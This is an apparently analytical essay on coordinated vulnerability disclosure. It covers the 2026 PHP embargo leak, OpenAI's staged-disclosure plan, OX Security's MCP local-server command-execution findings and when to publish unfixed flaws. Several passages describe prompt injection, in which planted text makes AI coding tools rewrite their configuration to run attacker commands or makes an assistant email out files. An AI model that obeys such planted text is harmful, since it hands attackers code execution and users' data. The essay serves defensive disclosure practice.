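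According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody knew a practical way to exploit it then. The later dates come from the Foundation and three news accounts: Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026), Redmond's *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (2026), and Barnes's *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026).

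| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 11 | Calif, a security firm, reports a way to run code; OpenAI reports the same root cause |
| August 24 | Wiz, another security firm, reports further attack routes |
| September 18 | OpenAI reports more attack routes |
| October 16 | Chainguard hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the same flaw that night, by its own account |
| October 20, about 15:00 UTC | The two CVE identifiers circulate online; PHP moves its release from October 22 to October 21 |
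| October 20, about 20:00 UTC | Calif publishes a video of the attack by mistake and then deletes it |
| October 21, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes software images that contain the fix |
| October 21, 14:00 UTC | Scheduled time of PHP's coordinated release |

Four teams found the same underlying problem within 66 days, after roughly two years in which PHP's developers knew of no working attack. These finds were not fully independent. Chainguard had a tip, and *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Calif was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in a programme that OpenAI runs. A flaw in an obscure connector would attract much less attention. But people who use the same model to search the same code may well find the same flaws, and attackers can use such models too.

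CERT/CC treats a second report of a flaw as a reason to reconsider the disclosure date, and PHP's team had a second report on the first day. The Foundation's security staff made fixing the flaw their top priority, but the release still took another 71 days.

To account for rediscovery, let *r* be the chance that an outsider finds the flaw and exposes or exploits it during the embargo. If that is independent of leaks, the chance that the embargo fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ(1 − *r*). With *p* at 2% and *r* at an illustrative 50%, the risk is about 53% for three parties and 73% for 30, so a short list of recipients is no longer enough to keep the flaw safe. Halving the embargo helps more. It would cut the risk for three parties to about 31%, again assuming that risk builds evenly over time.

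Chainguard's find also casts doubt on how much an early notice can safely reveal. Dan Lorenc, its chief executive, said his team used a leading AI model with a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. The tip they had received was little more than the product's name. Katie Moussouris, who has organised multi-party disclosures since 2008, wrote in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." Under its 2025 trial, Project Zero publishes a product's name a week after the report. That is a weaker hint than the one Chainguard received, because the list includes many products and doesn't suggest how severe the flaws are. Even so, the trade-off looks worse in late 2026 than it did when the trial began.

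Moussouris compares the case with a 2008 flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Vendors released patches written to obscure the problem, and Dan Kaminsky, the researcher who found it, asked others not to speculate in public. The details leaked by accident 13 days later. Withholding details after releasing a fix probably helps less today. Volker Dusch, who worked on the PHP fixes, said people can now turn a patch, or even compiled software, into an attack much faster than before (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*).

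### Who broke the PHP embargo, and why

At least three parties damaged the secrecy of the PHP fix. Someone circulated the CVE identifiers and Calif posted its video, and then Chainguard shipped early. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user admitted to an accidental breach and said they had not known of any restriction. The leak formula does not cover such a person, because they were never a party to the embargo.

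Chainguard's release is the disputed one. Like other distributors, the company had received the patch in advance. Lorenc explained the release in a LinkedIn post, which Barnes summarised and criticised. Lorenc said that the flaw had been easy to find, that much about the fix was already public, and that other security vendors had confirmed exploits in the wild by the evening of October 20. He said the disclosure guidelines allowed an early release in those circumstances, and that anyone could use Chainguard's images, not only its customers.

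Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the vendors had seen only people "probing, trying to exploit", with no confirmed success. The Foundation said that PHP's security team had found no working exploit by the time of the release. Adermann called the decision unilateral and said Chainguard had not communicated with the PHP team. Lorenc said he notified the disclosure group immediately. Both could be right if Lorenc notified a group of vendors after he had made the decision.

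Other evidence partly supports Lorenc. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches, which would be about three days before the CVE identifiers leaked. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) also reports that several security companies saw attempts before the release. These attempts suggest that the flaws were no longer fully secret, though they don't show that any attack succeeded.

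That doesn't mean Chainguard should have shipped alone. Its early release gave people who used its images the fix about six hours early. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) quotes the Foundation's published complaint that any attacker could study the fix in those images while every other PHP user was still waiting. If Lorenc believed attackers had a working exploit, the better course was to press the PHP team to release at once for everybody. CERT/CC doesn't recommend punishing people who leak, though it notes that others are free to choose whom they work with in future.

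Part of the quarrel arose because "active exploitation" was undefined. Redmond quotes the public notice in which PHP reserved the right to release early if details became public or if "evidence of active exploitation" appeared. CERT/CC says an embargo is effectively over once evidence indicates that attackers are using the flaw. Neither wording makes clear whether a failed attempt counts. Barnes, who thinks Chainguard was wrong, objects that someone is always probing, so probing alone can't be enough. A reporter can avoid this argument by using the first message to define the trigger and state who must be told when it occurs.

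For the reports on the insurer's leak, sent on December 7, 2026, day 90 falls on a Sunday, so the reporter might move publication to the Monday and write:

> We plan to publish on Monday, 8 March 2027, at 14:00 UTC. We may move this date to as late as 6 April if another organisation has to make a change. We will publish sooner if the technical details become public or if any recipient confirms a successful attack. Please tell all recipients about attempted attacks on the same day. You may protect your own users at any time in ways that do not reveal the flaw. Please do not release anything that reveals it without first agreeing a new time with the others.

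The exact hour and time zone are worth including because the leaked PHP identifiers circulated with the wrong release time and an inflated severity score, and companies that trusted the rumour would have planned around both. The sentence about protecting users matters more for AI products than it did for PHP, because outsiders can inspect a patched software image they download but not a change that a platform makes on its own servers, although they may notice that the assistant behaves differently.

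### OpenAI's five-stage plan

On October 21, the day of the PHP release, OpenAI published a plan for handling critical flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says the company had spent two months leading a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security providers on the PHP flaws. Zorz describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use leading AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
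2. Organisations that need a head start receive it. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, while a security vendor writes filters that block attacks.
3. The responders bring in government bodies. In the PHP case these included CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
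5. After the patch ships, the responders publish guidance and keep helping while operators install it.

Under the plan, early access depends on an organisation's protective role, how long it needs to act and whether it can handle sensitive information. Maintainers make the final decision, and each participant receives only what its job requires. One company might get signs of an attack to look for in its logs, while another gets a working exploit.

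Staging can reduce the risk of leaks considerably. Suppose three organisations know about the flaw for all 90 days and another 27 know for only the last nine. If each organisation's risk of leaking is 2% over the full 90 days and builds evenly, the 27 latecomers add as much risk as 2.7 organisations that knew from the start. The chance of a leak is then 1 − 0.98^5.7, or about 11%, compared with 45% if all 30 had known throughout. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because leaks may cluster near the end. According to Adermann, the PHP embargo held until two days before the planned release, and close to 100 vendors were working to it by then.

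Under the plan, participants should revisit the timeline if attackers exploit the flaw, if it leaks, if a public patch reveals it, or if a stalled repair increases the risk to users. The last condition is welcome because a vendor that has stopped making progress shouldn't benefit from a date it chose while it was still working on the repair. OpenAI leaves the length of the embargo open, asking maintainers, researchers and operators how long disclosure windows should run and how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak.

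It also assumes that the flawed system has maintainers who can make the final decision. PHP and the MCP specification do. In the insurer's leak, the platform, the connector's author and the model provider each maintain only their own part, and none has authority over the others' dates. A coordinator could make that decision if everyone agreed. If OpenAI's own product were involved, it would be awkward for OpenAI to lead the response and also decide which competitors heard first.

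### The maintainers' case for more time

The risks of leaks and rediscovery both favour short embargoes, but a short embargo doesn't help if the fix isn't ready. PHP's maintainers had good reasons to need more than a few weeks. The flaws were in memory management and error handling, which nearly every web request uses. The security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software, creating a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes on many outside extensions. The same faulty pattern could also appear in many places. Dusch told Barnes that missing even one of them would have been a problem, and another release would have followed.

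The PHP project publishes source code, but most people install PHP through a distributor such as Debian or Red Hat, or through a ready-made image built by someone else. After the code was finished, the distributors and image builders still needed time to package the fix. The team also helped coordinate repairs for versions that PHP no longer supports, while firms such as Cloudflare prepared filters for sites that wouldn't update immediately. Distributors were still packaging the fix when the leak forced the release a day early.

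The people who handle vulnerability reports may have little time for them. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors who read every report and try to reproduce it. Since July 1, the team had published 15 CVE identifiers and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI-assisted research has increased the number of reports. A fixed 45-day clock gives such a team the same time as a company with a thousand engineers, and an unpaid author of an MCP server probably has even less help than PHP does.

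PHP's history is also the best argument against leaving a date open. The team knew about the underlying problem in 2024, but work on a fix stalled and restarted for months because its members couldn't agree on a compromise. The Foundation called this "a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision process and lack of resources. The situation changed in August 2026, when outsiders proved the danger and several people could work on the fix full time. More time in 2025 would not have helped unless the team had decided which drawbacks to accept.

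Extra time also does not get every system patched. Greig cites one analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that are no longer supported. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Operators of such systems need to know about the flaw so they can block attacks or take a site offline, and a longer embargo only delays that warning.

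CERT/CC reasonably advises that a reporter may prefer to extend the embargo if the vendor has been cooperative and can explain the delay. A vendor that has had ample time and shows no good faith has no claim to an extension, because an embargo is a courtesy unless the parties have signed a binding agreement. A maintainer has a strong case for three more weeks if two distributors are still testing a finished fix. The case is weaker if the maintainer wants three months to keep discussing the design, and they should then at least offer a mitigation in the meantime.

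When a flaw involves several parties, the reporter should consult the others before agreeing to give one of them an extension. A platform that is ready on day 90 may have to leave its customers uninformed while a connector's author catches up, and the platform may know of attacks that the author hasn't seen.

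## A case in which each party declined: command launching in MCP

Extra time before disclosure doesn't help when nobody intends to change anything. On April 15, 2026, OX Security, which sells tools for finding software flaws, published an account of such a case involving the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It had found that some applications built on MCP let outsiders run commands on the computers that host them. OX wanted Anthropic to change the official software development kits (SDKs) that these applications share, but Anthropic replied that the SDKs worked as intended. The makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two toolkits for building on MCP, gave similar answers. OX therefore had to pursue the flaw one application at a time.

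### How a configuration entry becomes a command

An application can reach an MCP server in two ways. In remote mode, it contacts the server over a network. In local mode, which the documentation calls "stdio", it starts the server as a program on the same computer. The two then exchange messages through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers originally had local mode in mind, with a single application such as Claude Desktop connecting to a server.

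The application starts the server with a command from its configuration. An entry might name Python as the program and a file called myapp.py as its argument. The SDK passes both to the operating system, which runs the program with the application's permissions.

The SDK then checks whether the new program responds like an MCP server. If it doesn't, the SDK reports an error, but the command has already run. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes OX's full report, treats running the command before this check as a basic failure of design. But a program can't respond before it starts, so the SDK could only inspect the command itself beforehand.

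This is not dangerous when the computer's owner writes the configuration, because the owner could type the same command anyway. It becomes a flaw when an application lets someone else influence the entry. Suppose the insurer ran its assistant on a web server, with a settings page where any visitor could add a connector by entering a command. A visitor could then run programs on that server, read its files and copy its passwords.

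OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways in which this happened:

- The application has a settings page that accepts any command, sometimes without a login.
- The application permits only certain programs, but one of those programs will run a forbidden command if it receives it as an argument.
- Planted text makes an AI coding tool rewrite its own MCP configuration.
- The settings page offers only remote connections, but the application still accepts a local one if someone alters the request.

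In each case the command reaches the same part of the SDK, but different application developers made the mistakes that let it get there. OX emphasised the shared SDK code, while the companies that declined emphasised the developers' separate mistakes.

### The timeline

OX found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research tool whose users could supply the command for a local server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the tool relied on LangChain's MCP adapter, so the researchers first assumed the fault was there. They then traced it upstream to the official SDK.

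| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 22, 2025 | An MCP contributor proposes that applications must show users a local server's command before running it |
| December 2025 | Anthropic donates MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation |
| January 7, 2026 | OX contacts Anthropic |
| January 11, 2026 | OX reports the flaw to LangFlow, an AI workflow tool owned by IBM |
| March 18, 2026 | LangFlow's maintainers acknowledge the report |
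| April 15, 2026 | OX publishes |
| July 28, 2026 | MCP's maintainers release a new version of the specification |

The date of first contact comes from flyingpenguin's account. GPT Researcher has a 2025 CVE identifier, so OX had probably started work before then. The LangFlow dates come from OX Security's technical post, which says the team tried repeatedly and in various ways to reach the maintainers between January and March.

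OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the main public post, counts more than 30 separate disclosures. It says that after Anthropic declined to change the protocol, OX told the company it intended to publish, and Anthropic did not object. That is consistent with Anthropic's position, since it saw no vulnerability and so had little reason to ask for secrecy. But Anthropic's consent couldn't protect the users of other companies' products. OX published 98 days after first contacting Anthropic, slightly more than the customary 90. LangFlow received its report 94 days before publication but took 66 days to acknowledge it, so its maintainers had been engaged for only four weeks.

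OX did withhold some details. Its advisory describes three products only as "Undisclosed" and blacks out a detail about one of them. But OX named other products that had no fix and explained where the weakness was.

OX may also have sent its main request to too few parties. Its post describes MCP as "created and maintained by Anthropic", but as Tom's Hardware noted, Anthropic had already donated the protocol. Anthropic's engineers were still heavily involved in MCP, so writing to the company was reasonable. The project's current policy is to report to the SDKs' maintainers, which would at least put the question to people outside Anthropic.

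### What each party replied

According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how local servers work and said, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." LangChain said it was "the responsibility of the application author to validate and sanitize inputs from untrusted sources". FastMCP wrote, "We don't consider this a vulnerability", and pointed out that, under the specification, local mode starts a program by design.

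According to flyingpenguin's summary, Google called the behaviour a known issue in its coding tool, Gemini CLI, with no CVE identifier and no fix planned soon. The makers of Cursor, another coding tool, said the behaviour was by design because a user has to accept the change to the configuration file.

News coverage has caused some confusion about Anthropic's answer. ITPro quotes Anthropic as rejecting the report because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". The SDK doesn't ask anyone to approve a file change, so this reason makes little sense there, but it fits a coding tool that can edit its own configuration. OX lists MCP and Anthropic's Claude Code separately among its rejected reports, so Anthropic probably gave two answers to two reports. OX's main post supports the wording about a secure default and adds that Anthropic considers checking input the developer's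 job.

"Secure default" is easier to defend than it sounds, because the SDK runs nothing until a developer supplies a command. Model Context Protocol's security guidance also recommends local mode for servers on a user's own machine, because only the application that started the server can then access it, whereas a network connection might be open to other programs. OX was concerned with a different default. If a developer passes a user's input to the SDK without thinking about it, nothing stops the command or warns the developer.

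OX publicly names 13 projects and products whose makers rejected its findings, including software from Amazon and NVIDIA. It groups their reasons into three. Some makers said their product exists to let users run code. Others said they only supply the connection, so developers who use it must secure their own applications. The rest said the command runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it away from other users' data. OX accepts that a sandbox protects this data, but notes that an attacker could still use the computer to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the source of other traffic. Either would harm the company that pays for the computer, though much less than a leak of customers' data would.

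### The outcome by product

OX's main post listed ten entries. It marked three as patched and six as reported, and said that one developer had responded with a warning. The later advisory has more detail and adds four products. The last column below summarizes the advisory's account of each product.

| Product | CVE identifier | Status in April | Later advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Patched | Fixed in stable version 1.83.7 |
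| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched | All versions affected, entry awaiting an update |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched | Hosted service patched; version 0.15.0 affected |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning | Warning added from version 0.72.0 |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Reported | Versions 3.3.7 to 3.4.4 affected |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Reported | All versions affected |
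| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Reported | Version 4.3.1 affected |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Reported | Version 0.3.1 affected |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Reported | All versions affected, but not the official hosted service |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Reported | All versions affected |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Not listed | Affected versions given as ">3.1.0" |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Not listed | Affected up to version 4.10.0 |
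| LangFlow | None | Not listed | All versions affected |
| Letta | None | Not listed | Hosted service patched; all versions affected |

These statuses come from OX, and developers may have released fixes that the advisory doesn't mention. Anyone running one of these products in December 2026 should check its release notes. This is particularly important for Flowise, because ">3.1.0" could mean that later versions are vulnerable or could be a typo for "<3.1.0".

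The April table gave Bisheng and Jaaz the same identifier, CVE-2026-33224, and The Hacker News (2026) repeated the error. OX's advisory now assigns that number to Bisheng and CVE-2026-30616 to Jaaz. Someone running Jaaz who searched for the printed number could easily have been misled by reading that the developer had already patched the flaw. Public databases didn't necessarily help, because in June Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46955* (2026) listed CVE-2026-33224 with no product or severity rating. Its description covered several of OX's findings and mentioned Bisheng along with three other products.

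"Patched" also covers different situations. A company that runs LiteLLM needs only to install a numbered version. The developers of DocsGPT and Letta repaired their hosted services, but OX still lists the versions people run on their own computers as affected. Upsonic's users received a warning about running arbitrary commands, but the commands still work. FIRST defines remediation broadly enough to include such a warning.

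Windsurf was the only coding tool to receive an identifier. According to OX, planted text could make Windsurf's AI add a malicious server to the configuration, and the command then ran without further action by the user. The other coding tools that OX tested asked for at least one approval, so their makers didn't regard the problem as a vulnerability, even where users could approve a change without knowing what it contained.

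### How far to trust the exposure figures

OX's headline figures, all its own estimates, are more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. OX has a commercial interest in the subject, because the same post announces that OX's products now detect the pattern it describes. The flyingpenguin post isn't neutral either, because it promotes Wirken, its author's own software for running AI agents more securely.

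The download figure is a poor measure of how many people are at risk. flyingpenguin attributes 73 million downloads to MCP's Python SDK, 57 million to LiteLLM and 22 million to FastMCP, which add up to 152 million. If OX reached its total by adding these figures, it may have counted some installations twice, since the other two projects depend on the SDK. One developer's automated builds can also download the same package hundreds of times. In July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put SDK downloads at more than 400 million a month, and many of those must have gone into applications that never let an outsider choose a command.

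The server figures are more useful, but also uncertain. Using Shodan, a search engine for computers connected to the internet, OX found 7,374 servers that it considered vulnerable. The estimate of 200,000 assumes about 27 installations for each server OX found. Some servers were visible because their operators had ignored the software's intended use. For example, Shodan showed 915 copies of LangFlow, which OX itself describes as designed for local deployment.

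The strongest evidence doesn't depend on these estimates. OX says it ran commands on six live services with paying customers, and several developers changed their products after hearing from it. Other researchers had also reported flaws with the same core problem in MCP Inspector, LibreChat, WeKnora, Cursor and a tool for creating MCP servers. Alongside OX's findings, the MCP Inspector flaw looks more like an early example of a mistake that developers keep making, although the NSA's description made the fix look like an ordinary repair of one product.

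### What has changed in MCP

After OX's first report, Anthropic updated MCP's security policy to advise developers to use MCP adapters, especially local ones, with caution and to emphasise that developers are responsible for securing their own code. flyingpenguin dismissed this as "A documentation change. Not a code change." That is accurate, but the warning can still help a developer who reads it before building a settings page.

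By July 2026, Model Context Protocol's policy stated more explicitly that the SDK's local mode "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious server can run any code once someone starts it. Anyone who runs local servers with reduced permissions has to enforce that separation themselves. The maintainers still accept reports of injection bugs in the SDKs, so a reporter could argue that OX's finding qualifies. The maintainers could answer that an injection bug makes a program run something its developer did not intend, whereas here the SDK runs exactly the command it receives.

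The specification released on July 28 did not settle the dispute. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists many changes, including to sessions, authorisation and error codes, but no limit on the commands that local mode can start. It also introduces a minimum of 12 months between marking a feature for removal and removing it. If the maintainers had marked local mode for removal that day, it would have remained in the specification until at least July 2027, although an SDK could add a warning much sooner.

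Kale (2026), who builds agent systems that use MCP, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July revision moves security enforcement further from the protocol towards companies' own systems and developers. The argument is about the whole revision, not this dispute, but if it is right, application developers are now responsible for more of the checks that OX found them missing. In September, OX reported security shortcomings in a larger study of more than 15,000 MCP servers (Muncaster, 2026, *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*).

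MCP had one relevant rule before OX's report. In *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, Delimarsky (2025) proposed requiring any application that offers one-click installation of a local server to show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user's approval. The maintainers have adopted this rule, and their guidance also recommends running local servers in a sandbox and highlighting risky commands.

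The consent rule works when the user owns the computer, but it doesn't protect LangFlow, where the person entering the command may be the attacker and would simply approve it. The rule might have helped with the coding tools if it applied to every configuration change, since several of them requested approval without making sure users knew what they were approving. But it covers only one-click installation, and Delimarsky acknowledged that users may approve malicious commands despite warnings.

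### Whether the SDK should have changed

OX mainly argues that one upstream change would protect everyone downstream, while leaving the job to application developers requires thousands of people to each notice the danger. "Developers are not security engineers", its researchers told ITPro. Repeated findings of the same flaw support their argument. When unrelated teams keep making the same mistake with the same function, its maintainers should probably make it harder to misuse, even if each team was at fault.

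The companies that declined also have a strong argument. Local mode exists to start a program of the developer's choice. The SDK receives only the command, with no indication of whether it came from the developer's own file or a stranger's web form, which is information the application has. A developer can also use local mode safely by setting a fixed command in advance. Because safe use is possible, the CVE rules on shared specifications point to a separate identifier for each vulnerable product rather than one for MCP. The identifiers in OX's list follow this pattern.

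Whether OX's remedies would have worked is a separate question. flyingpenguin lists four, and they differ a good deal:

| OX's proposal | What it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run only commands declared in a manifest, a file prepared in advance | A visitor entering a new command | Developers would need a manifest even for a server they are still writing |
| Block high-risk programs by default | Direct use of those programs | Many servers need general-purpose programs, such as Python, that can run any code |
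| Require a "dangerous mode" setting before accepting arguments that can change | Developers exposing the feature without realising it | Some developers will switch it on and forget about it |
| Require marketplaces to accept only manifests signed by verified developers | Anonymous uploads of malicious servers | It does nothing about an application's own settings page |

Both sides can learn from Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Its developers knew about the risk, so they allowed only certain programs and removed special characters from the input. OX got past these checks in one step by passing the forbidden command as an argument to a permitted program. OX concluded that individual developers' filters are not enough, and flyingpenguin considers this the most important case in the report. But a list of permitted programs in the SDK could have had the same flaw, and every application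 would have inherited it. The SDK's maintainers might have written a better filter than Flowise did, but they would also have had to allow for far more legitimate uses.

A change in the SDK would also take time to reach everyone, although OX's main post claims it would protect them "instantly". MCP has official SDKs in ten languages, and each would need the change. Every application developer would then have to adopt the new version, and everyone who runs the application on their own computer would have to install it. CERT/CC's Android example shows how many users a fix can fail to reach this way. A strict new rule would stop some existing applications from working, which gives their developers a reason not to upgrade. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, told ITPro that the refusal to patch suggests the problem "isn't easily fixable without breaking functionality".

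The "dangerous mode" setting has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. In OX's example, a developer would have to add one line before the SDK accepted arbitrary commands. LangFlow's developers might well have added that line, because their product lets users add servers, and the setting would then not have stopped an attacker. But they would have had to decide to allow arbitrary commands, and anyone reviewing the code could have searched for the line. The maintainers could have introduced the setting as a warning first, so that existing applications kept working.

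On this evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the SDK did not contain a vulnerability in the usual sense, but wrong to rely only on a note in the documentation. The applications that let outsiders choose commands had flaws that their developers had to fix whatever Anthropic did. But a warning in the SDK could have helped the developers of every application built on it, with almost no extra work for them.

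OX may have made that modest change harder to obtain by proposing it alongside three larger ones and calling the whole design a critical vulnerability. A maintainer who rejects that description can easily reject all four proposals. If OX had requested the warning separately, as a safety improvement, maintainers could have accepted it without agreeing that MCP was flawed.

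## Deciding whether and what to publish when no one will fix the flaw

According to CERT/CC, a vendor's explicit refusal to fix a flaw effectively ends the reporter's "implied obligation" to the coordination process with that vendor. The reporter may then publish, bring in a coordinator or drop the matter. This applies only if the vendor has reviewed the report, finished assessing it and said that it won't work on a fix. A form reply that closes a report as out of scope may not qualify, because the vendor may not have looked at the flaw.

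The rule covers one vendor at a time. In the insurer's case, suppose the platform refuses to require approval for outgoing email while the connector's author is still writing code to restrict which addresses can receive it. The reporter has no further obligation to the platform but has promised the author a publication date, and publishing earlier would reveal the flaw to attackers before the author's fix is ready.

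### When another party is still working on a fix

If the reporter waits for the slowest willing party, that party's users get a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. Waiting makes the most sense when the pending change would protect nearly everyone. Once the connector's author limits where the tool can send email, every customer of that connector is safe from this leak, whatever the platform does. But customers who use a different email connector on the same platform gain nothing from the wait. The wait therefore needs a limit, such as the 120 days suggested earlier.

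The reporter could instead publish only the part that a vendor has refused to fix. This works when the flaws are separate. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* describes three flaws in three products, two with CVE identifiers and one that Microsoft rejected as working as intended. The rejected flaw can be described without revealing the other two. With a combination flaw, describing the refused part usually reveals the rest. An attacker who reads that a platform won't ask for approval before a connector sends email only has to write the planted sentence.

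Publishing everything immediately, with mitigations, informs deployers soonest. But it would break a promise to the connector's author, who did what the reporter asked and would face attacks before finishing the fix. Other vendors would then have less reason to cooperate with that reporter. Early publication is easier to justify if attackers are already using the flaw, or if deployers can protect themselves fully without the author's change.

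In most cases the reporter should keep the date agreed with the willing parties and stop giving the refusing vendor any say over it. Before that date, the reporter can publish the general advice about email tools and shared folders without naming a product or saying that anyone has found a flaw.

A vendor's refusal to fix a flaw can also endanger the embargo. A vendor that sees no vulnerability has little reason to keep the report private, and its engineers might discuss it in a public issue tracker. The reporter should tell the vendor that another organisation is still working on a change and ask it not to discuss the report publicly until the publication date.

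### Steps before publication

1. Confirm the refusal in writing. The reporter restates the decision in a sentence or two and asks whether it is final, whether staff reproduced the flaw, and whether it covers the whole chain or only the vendor's own component.
2. Ask who the vendor thinks should act. "The developer is responsible" could mean the connector's author, the platform or the insurer's IT department.
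3. Tell that party, if it hasn't already received the report, and include the vendor's reasoning if the vendor has agreed to share it.
4. Send every recipient a notice of intent, which gives the publication date and asks for corrections.
5. Choose the level of detail, based on what has changed by then.

The first step sometimes reopens the conversation. FIRST lists reasons why a vendor might not fix a flaw, and most of them leave something else to ask for:

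| Reason for refusing | What the reporter can ask for |
|---|---|
| Staff could not reproduce the flaw | The model, settings and number of runs they used |
| The vendor no longer supports the product | A prominent warning and the name of a supported replacement |
| A fix would cost too much or break other software | A mitigation, even one that removes some function |
| The vendor doesn't consider it a vulnerability | A clearer warning in the documentation |

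FIRST also says that a vendor in this position should publish a statement explaining why it has not fixed the flaw. Reporters should always ask for one, so that deployers can read the vendor's reasons in its own words.

In the insurer's case, suppose the platform refuses on January 11, 2027 and says that the file-storage service should limit what connectors can read. The reporter writes to the storage service on January 13, which is day 37. Under the rule suggested earlier, a necessary party told on day 37 gets at least until day 82, so publication can stay on March 8. The reporter sends the platform this notice two weeks before that date:

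> On 11 January you told us that you will not require approval before a connector sends email, and that the file-storage service should act instead. We told that service on 13 January. We plan to publish on Monday, 8 March 2027, at 14:00 UTC, and we attach our draft. Please send any corrections by 1 March, along with any statement you would like us to include. Another organisation is still preparing a change, so please do not discuss the flaw publicly before 8 March.

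CERT/CC suggests giving a vendor that has stopped replying a few days' notice before publication. Two weeks is more useful here because the platform may want to correct the draft or reconsider fixing the flaw. The extra time adds little risk, as the platform already has the report. The draft should leave out anything the other parties have said in confidence.

### How much detail to publish

FIRST describes two extremes, limited advance notice and full disclosure. A limited advance notice names the product but not the type of flaw, as OpenSSL's five-day warning did in 2016. In full disclosure, the finder publishes the technical details before a fix exists, possibly with a working test. Two intermediate levels suit AI products better.

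| Level | What deployers can do with it | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Limited advance notice | Check whether they use the product and reserve staff | A product to search for flaws |
| Configuration warning, which describes the risky combination without naming products | Separate the tools or require approvals today | Very little, since the general risk is public |
| Advisory without a working attack, which gives products, versions, the chain of conditions and each party's reply | Decide product by product, search their logs and question their vendors | A plan, for which they still have to write the attack |
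| Full technical detail | Test their own systems and check that a mitigation works | An attack they can copy |

Advance notices work best when a fix is coming. Oracle, for example, announces its quarterly security patches five days ahead so that customers can prepare to install them. If nobody plans a fix, such a notice gives deployers nothing to prepare for. The PHP case showed that skilled people can find a serious flaw from little more than a product's name. A limited notice about a flaw that nobody will fix may therefore help attackers more than deployers.

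FIRST advises finders to consider withholding or delaying a working test so that attackers must develop their own. This protects users less when the attack is a plain English sentence, which anyone who understands the attack chain could write in minutes. Still, deployers rarely need the original text. The reporter can give them a harmless test, such as text planted in a file that asks the assistant to add an agreed word to its reply, and send the real one only to vendors and security companies that need it. The harmless test shows whether the assistant obeys text in a file, but not whether the rest of the chain would work.

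Publishing details of a flaw can also harm companies the reporter never contacted. FIRST cites a paper presented in January 2015 about a dangerous use of Apache Commons Collections, a widely used software library. That November, a blog post included working attacks on several products, based on the paper's technique. Nobody had told the library's maintainers about the paper or warned the product makers before the blog post. Such conduct is unusual. FIRST also cites a survey of about 400 researchers, in which 4% practised full disclosure and 92% practised some form of coordinated disclosure.

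### How one party's fix can expose the others

If one party is willing to fix the flaw, its fix may reveal the flaw before the reporter publishes anything. When a developer releases corrected open-source code, anyone can compare it with the previous version and look for the same mistake elsewhere.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) reports that the security company Cyata found flaws in MCP's reference server for Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. The flaws affected default installations of versions released before December 18, 2025. That implies a corrected version was available from that day, but the public report came on January 20, 2026. For 33 days, an attacker could have studied the changes while developers of similar servers had no public warning. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* says that many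 third-party servers may repeat these flaws because their developers used the Git server as a model.

Other developers may not notice a public fix. A program called djbdns had a public mitigation in 1999 for the DNS flaw that vendors patched together in 2008. According to FIRST, people discussed the mitigation's importance on public mailing lists, but many other DNS programs lacked it until someone demonstrated a practical attack nine years later.

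Vendors can reduce this gap by mentioning copies in their advisories. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, recommended "ensuring any forked or derivative code is patched" in a bulletin about its MCP server for managing cloud accounts. People who run a modified copy can learn from this that an update to the official version won't protect them.

When a flaw affects several parties, a visible fix from any one of them effectively makes it public for all. The reporter should have the advisory ready for the day that fix is released, especially if another vendor has refused to act, because that vendor's users will have only the advisory to help them. However, a platform can usually make changes on its own servers earlier without forcing publication.

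### LayerX and Claude Desktop Extensions

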